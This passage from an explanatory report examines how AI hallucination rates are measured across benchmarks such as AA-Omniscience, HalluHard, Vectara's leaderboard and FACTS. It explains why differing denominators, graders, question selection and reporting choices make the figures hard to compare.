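Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and GPT-6.2 Astra second. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The figure for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, also at its highest effort, was 55%.

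The table combines these results with the company's leaderboard from shortly before the two newest models came out. It includes two versions of Google's Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1. Figures marked with an asterisk were calculated from the rounded published figures, so they are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong, share of misses | Wrong, share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
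| GPT-6.2 Astra | 68% or more* | 59% | 19% or less* | 49 or more* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69%* | 22%* | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59%* | 11% | 5%* | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49% or less* | 4% | 2–4%* | 46 or less* |

The limits for GPT-6.2 Astra are based on the assumption that Fable 5.1 was among the models it beat on accuracy. The limits for Gemini 4 Argon follow from the fact that its net score was not in the top three.

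Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more false ones. Someone who will check every answer might still prefer Fable 5.1, but Gemini 4 Carbon looks like the better choice for someone who won't, at least on questions like these and without search. Gemini 4 Argon behaves much like model B.

The Fable results include answers from more than one model. Anthropic's safety filters can pass a message to another Claude model, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists Fable 5.2 as tested with this fallback. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 had answered about 8% of the tasks set for Fable 5, mostly science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another testing company, Vals AI, published two sets of Fable 5 scores, one that included the fallback answers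 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. To calculate a hallucination rate, a tester would also have to decide whether to count a safety refusal as an abstention. If refusals count as abstentions, they lower the share of misses that are wrong answers without making the model any better at recognizing what it doesn't know.

Laboratories' own figures are harder to compare. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Even if all effort settings were equally good, picking the highest of several noisy scores would raise the figure a little. A user who stays on one setting may not get that result. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that the model's system card does not always explain its tests properly. The article gives OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark as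 an example.

### High accuracy with a high rate

In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had listed on AA-Omniscience, at 57%. A table published in May by the software company CodingFleet gives the same accuracy, along with a hallucination rate of 86% and a net score of 20.1. These are model A's results. The two percentages are compatible because the 57% is a share of all questions, while the 86% is a share of the 43% that the model did not answer correctly.

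Readiness to answer also raises both figures. A model that attempts almost every question gets credit for half-remembered facts and lucky guesses that a cautious model would withhold, but it also answers most of the remaining questions wrongly instead of abstaining. Gemini 3 Pro showed this combination at the test's launch. Its accuracy was 53%, 14 points above the previous leader, Grok 4, but its net score was only 13, so it must have answered about 40% of all the questions wrongly.

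The share of misses that are false answers can rise even as false answers become rarer. A model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong ones and one abstention would have a rate of 90%, slightly worse than model A's, although it made a quarter as many errors. A model that knows little can also have a low rate. MiniCPM5-1B, which is too small to store many facts, had the lowest rate, 1%, on a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published in autumn 2026. On a hard test, it can have such a rate only by abstaining most of the time.

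A model's accuracy and its tendency to decline questions it can't answer vary separately. In Jackson and colleagues' paper, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had 39% accuracy. Of the questions they didn't answer correctly, GPT-5 gave false answers to 81% and Grok 4 to only 64%, a difference of about 10 false answers in every 100 questions asked. Claude 4.5 Haiku was less accurate than either but had a low rate of false answers on this measure. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems with search tools, because a model that flags a gap in its knowledge can look the answer up.

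Whether Fable 5.1, released in September, improved on Fable 5 depends on the measure. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate, the share of misses answered wrongly, also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. In every 100 questions, the new model gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so its net score was unchanged. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the older model was better.

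### One try or several

All these figures come from one answer to each question. Testers who repeat a question k times can also report how often the model is right at least once (the Pass@K measure described earlier) or right every time. If the tries are independent and each has probability p of being right, the probability that all k are right is pᵏ.

Accuracy on a single try determines neither result for a whole test, because p differs between questions. Here are two imaginary models with the same accuracy:

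| Model | One try | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance on every question | 80% | Over 99.9% | 33% |
| Always right on 80% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Being right at least once is useful if something can pick out the right answer, as a set of tests can for a computer program. A person who asks for a date has no such check and would have to choose among five dates. The last column is the better guide for that person. It also matters to a business that handles the same request thousands of times.

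The gap between the first and last columns depends on how a model's mistakes are spread across the questions. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions five times and gets three wrong in each round, for a score of 97% per round. If it misses the same three questions every time, it is always right on the other 97. If it never misses the same question twice, its 15 mistakes fall on 15 different questions, and it is always right on only 85.

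Models get one try at each question in AA-Omniscience, which is enough to estimate an average but not to show whether a wrong answer would recur. For a model with 1,200 misses out of 3,000, a rate of 59% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 55% could be mostly chance.

### Answers that change between days

When a question is repeated within minutes, the answers vary mainly because of random sampling, but over weeks they can also vary because the company has changed the chatbot. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff compared the answers with prepared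 ones and judged them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. They counted a chatbot as consistent if it gave materially the same answer over time and when the wording changed.

The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive ones. Some answers presented an old figure or policy as current, and others gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four. A test of fixed facts would miss these kinds of failures. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

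With 22 questions, each answer changes the measured rate by 4.5 percentage points, so the report is more useful for identifying types of failure than for estimating a rate. It's also hard to tell from the report why an answer changed, because the chatbot may have sampled a different response, found a different web page or moved to a newer model.

In a separate analysis, Full Fact checked chatbots before and after it published fact checks on the same subjects. Grok at first said correctly that Keir Starmer had not banned Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, from the UK, but it invented a remark by Mamdani about the country's "moral compass". After the fact check appeared, Grok dropped the remark but falsely claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor. Marking each answer only as right or wrong would count both as wrong and miss the change between them.

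### What can distort a rate

**Faulty answer keys.** Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty. Errors in the key affect low rates most. If three of model A's 37 wrong answers were really right, the share of its misses that were wrong answers would fall only from 86% to 85%. But if both of model B's wrong answers were right, its share would fall from 4% to zero. A comparison between two very cautious models can therefore depend on a few bad questions, which someone has to check by hand.

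**Automatic graders.** A model's hallucination rate depends on where the grader draws the line between wrong and partly correct answers. If the grader moved three of model A's wrong answers into the partly correct group, the model's rate would fall to 79%. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, so it attempted an answer on 80% of the questions it didn't get right. Artificial Analysis's September article gives this share as 72.6%. Partly correct answers probably account for the difference.

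A test's conditions can also change while its name stays the same. The Decoder reported a rate of 55% for Fable 5 in June, and Artificial Analysis reported 63.6% in September. The difference seems more likely to come from a change in grading or settings than from a change in what the model knew. Comparing rates from different months therefore takes as much care as comparing rates with different denominators.

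**Leaked questions.** Training a model on a test's questions and answers will inflate its score on that test. Artificial Analysis (2025) published 600 questions when it launched AA-Omniscience. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) explained that it had since removed those questions from the test and released a new sample. Across 86 models, net scores on the new public questions and the private ones correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

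This agreement is weak evidence that leaks don't matter, because Artificial Analysis chose the public sample to match the private set's results, and the models could not yet have been trained on it. If later models' results on the two sets diverged, that would be a sign of leakage. SimpleQA's questions have been public since 2024, and it has no private set for this comparison.

Test makers often keep the questions that models get wrong, so the results exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test that starts from questions of interest to many users, with answers found in Wikipedia, and keeps only the ones that are hard for models. The failure rate on the remaining questions is a poor estimate of the rate on the original set.

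Removing easy questions affects the three rates differently. Take a model with 600 right answers, 300 wrong ones and 100 abstentions, and remove 200 questions that it gets right:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 30% | 38% |
| Wrong, share of attempts | 33% | 43% |
| Wrong, share of misses | 75% | 75% |

The last row doesn't change, because none of the removed questions were misses. This stability is an advantage of the measure Artificial Analysis uses. When the company removed questions that had become too easy and made other changes, the same models' net scores fell by an average of 2 points.

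Selecting questions can also be unfair to particular models. If a test keeps the questions that one model got wrong on a single try, some of those failures were bad luck, and the model would do better on a second try. Until someone asks it the questions again, the test makes it look worse than an equally good model that wasn't used to select them.

SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience test models without tools to measure the knowledge stored in their parameters. Many people use chatbots with search on, where errors have other causes. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI reported an audit of six commercial chatbots on questions about current news. Its researchers classified 1,497 wrong answers with the help of three language models. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in 32.7% it had answered from a related source that gave different facts. When a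 chatbot did find a correct source, it almost always took the right answer from it. Most of these errors depended on which page the chatbot found, so a low hallucination rate without search does not guarantee a low rate with it.

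## Measuring hallucination in long answers, summaries and everyday use

Researchers score long answers claim by claim because a long answer, unlike most one-line answers, can be partly right and partly wrong. A biography might contain 40 correct details and one invented award.

### Scoring claim by claim

The method has four steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each assert one thing and make sense by themselves.
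2. Look for evidence about each claim, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or on the web.
3. Label each claim as supported or not.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total.

Sewon Min and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023 with FActScore, which checks biographies against Wikipedia. In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a set of prompts for long answers on a wider range of subjects. Their checking program, SAFE, uses a language model to write five search queries for each claim and judge the claim from the results.

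Suppose a model writes this about the invented lighthouse at Cape Marrow: "Robert Stevenson designed the lighthouse. It stands on the Norwegian coast, dates from 1838 and is 32 meters tall. It is among the most admired in the region."

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Stevenson designed it | A register names Ines Dahl | Not supported |
| It stands on the Norwegian coast | A map | Supported |
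| It dates from 1838 | The register | Supported |
| It is 32 meters tall | The register | Supported |
| It is among the most admired in the region | No source settles this | Unclear |

Three of the five claims are supported, so the score is 60%. Liu and colleagues recommend that if nobody can evaluate a claim, it should be marked as unknown, not as a hallucination. If the tester therefore leaves out the vague last claim, the score rises to 75%.

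How a program splits the text into claims affects the score just as much. For the same text, a program that treats the whole second sentence as one claim finds support for one of two checkable claims, or 50%. One that also extracts "the lighthouse had a designer" finds support for four of five, or 80%.

Length changes the score too. If the model adds five safe remarks, such as that lighthouses warn ships about rocks, eight of its nine checkable claims have support and the score is 89%, although the designer is still wrong. A model can also get 100% by making one true claim and stopping. LongFact discourages this with a target number of facts, K. With S supported claims and N unsupported ones,

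precision P = S / (S + N), recall R = min(S/K, 1), score = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 10, the single true claim scores only 0.18, while the original lighthouse answer, without its vague claim, scores 0.43.

A low error rate per claim can still mean that many answers contain an error. If 1% of claims are false and the errors are independent, about 40% of answers with 50 claims will contain at least one error. The real share would be lower if errors cluster, as Chakrabarti found they do.

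Strong models now make few errors on the older tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 with thinking but no web access got about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact and about 4% on FActScore. With web access, the reported error rate was about 1% on both. These tests mostly cover subjects that many web pages describe.

### HalluHard

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built *HalluHard* as a harder test. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions based on the conversation, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

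The checking program extracts claims that come with a reference, then runs up to five rounds of web searches for each. Unlike SAFE, which uses only search snippets, it opens web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages. GPT-5-mini then checks whether the reference exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. To limit costs, the team checked five claims per reply from 100 conversations in each of the three citation-based subjects.

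Programming replies seldom cite anything, so the judge checks them for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist. A single one makes the whole reply count as a hallucination. The table covers the two models that the team tested both with and without web search. Each cell gives the rate without search, then the rate with it.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
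| Research | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

These results date from February 2026, and both companies have since released much stronger models. Without search, the averages for all the models ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano. Search helped most with research and medicine, but it did not clearly improve GPT-5.2's legal answers or Claude's code.

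The 84% rate also counts true statements with the wrong source, so it is not the share of claims that were false. A model without search has to cite from memory. On the research questions, search cut the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of the claims still went beyond what the source supported. Fan and colleagues illustrate this kind of error with a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is real, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

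The average also mixes units, because three of its four figures are shares of claims and the fourth, for programming, is a share of whole replies. A longer program has more places where a nonexistent function could appear, so the programming figure depends on length in a way the other three don't.

To test the judge, two graduate students spent about ten hours labeling more than 120 claims from ten replies about research. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of decisions about support, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. With so few claims, the margin of error on the 87.9% is about 6 points either way. The students labeled none of the legal, medical or programming replies.

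The team separately tested models with short questions about obscure artworks and papers, and about others the team had invented. Models more often declined questions about the invented works and guessed about the obscure ones. This fits the Karpathy case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name was enough to suppress a refusal.

### Errors that carry over between turns

In the three subjects that require citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in models' first replies appeared again later. Fan and colleagues conclude that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found the same when they planted wrong answers in a conversation's history.

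Reuse of wrong references is well documented here, but it is uncertain how much of the increase it explains. Most wrong references did not reappear, and follow-up questions may ask for more obscure details. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the questions becoming narrower, so changes in the questions could also explain part of a rise. Replacing a false reference in the first reply with a real one, then letting the conversation continue, would separate the effect of reuse from the effect of the questions.

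### Faithfulness to a supplied text

When a user supplies a document, a tester can check the answer against that document alone. Vectara, which sells tools for searching and summarizing business documents, runs a well-known ranking of models based on this idea. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 private articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects from sport to law. Vectara instructs the model to use only the article and not to infer anything. Its detection program, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

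The rate is a share of the summaries a model writes, so a model that refused the hardest articles would look better. For this reason, Vectara also publishes an answer rate and limited its top 25 to models that answered at least 95% of the time. When Vectara replaced an easier set of articles with the current one in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

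Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the detector. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by Vectara staff and others, put the accuracy of automatic detectors, including an open version of HHEM, below 80%. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 80% of faithful summaries and 80% of unfaithful ones. If 5% of a model's summaries were unfaithful, the detector would flag 23% of all its summaries (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2). If 10% were unfaithful, it would flag 26%. Both rates would be far too high, and the two models would look almost equally reliable even though one produced unfaithful summaries twice as often.

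The ranking uses Vectara's commercial version of HHEM, which can't raise false alarms that often, because then no model could have a rate of 3.3%. But a low rate doesn't show how many unfaithful summaries the detector misses.

Vectara has developed a second judge, FaithJudge, which *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* presents as a response to the limits of existing detectors. FaithJudge is a language model that is given examples of hallucinations marked by people. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5 72B. These rates are not comparable with HHEM's because FaithJudge's ranking covers answering questions and describing data as well as summarizing.

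Google DeepMind (2025) and the data science platform Kaggle run FACTS, a group of four tests. One covers stored knowledge, one web search and one questions about images. The fourth, Grounding, asks for answers based only on a long document. InfoQ (2026) counts 3,513 examples in all, some public and some private. At the launch in December 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard* gave these scores, where higher is better:

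| Model | Grounding | Stored knowledge | Search | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 53.6 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best average but scored 5 points lower than its predecessor on faithfulness to documents. That gap is larger than the margins of error, which are about 2 points for each model.

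Subtracting a Grounding score from 100 doesn't give a hallucination rate, because in the original version of the test an answer could also fail for not properly addressing the user's request. The judges are language models here too, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, according to The Decoder. Using judges from two companies limits the effect of any bias toward models from a judge's own company, but both companies have models in the ranking.

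### Artificial worlds

Researchers can avoid an unreliable judge by testing models in an invented world where a program stores every fact. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) do this using their earlier definition of hallucination. Their three settings are rooms on a grid with doors, fires and floods; chess positions; and records of an AI agent working on a Linux computer. The program controls what information the model receives and computes the right answers, so most labels need neither a human nor a model as judge. For instance, a notice in a room may contradict what the model has already observed. The rules give priority to the observation, but models tended to follow the notice.

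The grid setting has 839 questions. The table shows wrong answers as a percentage of each type.

| Model | What is visible now | What it saw earlier | What an action will cause | What it can't determine | Several rooms combined | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, thinking | 0.4 | 5.9 | 25.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 20.1 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 1.7 | 3.8 | 25.2 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
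| Kimi K2.6 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 47.4 | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 |

GPT-5.5's error rate was 5.0% overall but 25.3% on questions about cause and effect, so a test with more of those questions would have produced a much higher overall rate. The error rate also varied with how the input was presented. GPT-5.5 was wrong 1.1% of the time when it read a list of objects, 3.1% when it read a map drawn in text characters, and 21.3% when it received both along with its earlier observations.

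The settings that make exact labels possible are further from ordinary use. Many people would call a wrong prediction about a spreading fire a reasoning error, and Fan and colleagues explicitly exclude reasoning errors from hallucination. The Linux setting is closer to real work, but GPT-5.4 wrote its questions and the team kept only difficult ones. Models that rarely overclaimed in the grid rooms had trouble judging when to abstain in the Linux setting.

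### Everyday conversations

Developers can test models on the kinds of questions people ask in everyday use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, includes results on prompts chosen to represent ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. A grading model with web access listed the factual claims in each reply and checked them for errors. It marked 4.5% of GPT-5's claims as wrong when the model used thinking, compared with 12.7% for the older o3. The share of replies with at least one major error was 4.8% for GPT-5 and 22.0% for o3.

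These numbers reflect what a ChatGPT user would encounter more closely than any exam does, but nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test. The grader agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch errors the people had missed. Even so, disagreement on one claim in four is large compared with an error rate of one in twenty. The comparison with o3 is more reliable than either model's error rate alone, because the same grader marked both models.

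Published figures can also change without any change in the model. Fortune compared archived launch-day copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Early copies gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A copy from that evening gave 2% and 9.4%, which increased the reported improvement from about threefold to nearly fivefold. OpenAI described the changes to the announcement as fixes to make the numbers reflect its best estimate of available performance.

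Outside organizations can test chatbots with realistic questions, since they can't see users' private conversations. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study of how chatbots answer questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, rated about 3,000 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact.

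They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing.

The 45% that news reports often quoted includes answers that lacked a source but made no false statement, so it is not a hallucination rate. The 20% is closer to one, though it includes outdated facts, such as naming Francis as pope after his death. The raters knew their subject well and worked in many languages, but they worked for organizations with a stake in how chatbots use and credit their reporting. The answers date from spring 2025, so the rates describe products that have since changed a great deal.

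### What users notice and what courts record

Surveys measure the errors people remember noticing. In August 2025, the Pew Research Center asked a sample of US adults about getting news from chatbots. About half of those who got news this way said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate. This is a share of people rather than of answers, so it depends partly on how often people use chatbots. Someone who asks ten questions a day will meet more errors than someone who asks one a month, even if the chatbot is equally reliable for both.

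People also can't report an error they didn't recognize, and they may reject a true answer. In the same survey, about a third of the people who got news from chatbots found it generally difficult to tell what was true. Pew draws its sample to represent the whole adult population, so the survey is good evidence about trust and experience, but it can't show how often chatbots are wrong.

Estimating a hallucination rate from counts of court cases is even harder. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court penalized a lawyer for submitting a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of similar decisions, which contained several hundred by late 2025. To calculate a rate, someone would also need to know how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI and how many citations those filings contained.

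The numerator is incomplete too, because a case appears only if someone notices the fabrication and the court mentions it. One case may also involve one false citation or twenty. If lawyers used chatbots ten times as often and the chatbots invented half as many citations per filing, the number of bad filings could still rise sharply. More careful checking by judges would also raise the count. The cases do prove that fabrications cause real harm, and they show how these errors get past professionals.

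By contrast, Rao and colleagues started with every web link that a set of models produced, so they could calculate what share was invented. They checked 53,090 links from ten models and research agents, and classified between 3.0% and 13.3% as invented, depending on the system. The two agents that write long reports had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary models with search. That difference comes from Google's agent, which had a rate of 13.3%, while OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the ordinary models.

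The team describes its rates as lower limits, but they could be too high, because a real page that went offline before the Wayback Machine saved it would also count as invented. Results varied widely by subject. In the team's other set of questions, 4.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links were dead in mathematics, compared with 17.4% in medicine.

### GPT-5 across the tests

Enough of these tests included GPT-5 to show how much its results can vary between tests. The settings differed, and some sources don't state how much reasoning the model used.

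| Test | What the percentage counts | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact, no search | Wrong claims | About 1% |
| FActScore, no search | Wrong claims | About 4% |
| ChatGPT-style prompts, with search | Replies with a major error | 4.8% |
| SimpleQA, with search | Questions not answered correctly | 4.9% |
| Vectara | Summaries that HHEM flags | Over 10% |
| FACTS Grounding | Answers that fail for any reason | 30% |
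| HalluHard, no search | Cited claims that fail, and replies with faulty code | 65% |
| AA-Omniscience, no search | Wrong answers among questions it didn't get right | 81% |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because some are shares of claims and others are shares of replies, summaries or missed questions. LongFact and most of HalluHard both count claims, but even their rates shouldn't be averaged. LongFact's questions cover well-documented subjects, and its grading accepts support from anywhere on the web. HalluHard's questions cover specialized subjects, and its grading also checks the source the model cited. The midpoint of the two rates, 33%, wouldn't be a good estimate for either kind of question.

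Converting the figures into ranks doesn't solve the problem either. Gemini 3 Pro came first on FACTS overall but was not in Vectara's top 25, which the small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led. A law firm that wants contract summaries would learn more from Vectara's results for legal articles than from any combined score, and someone who asks a chatbot for case law without search would learn more from HalluHard's legal questions.
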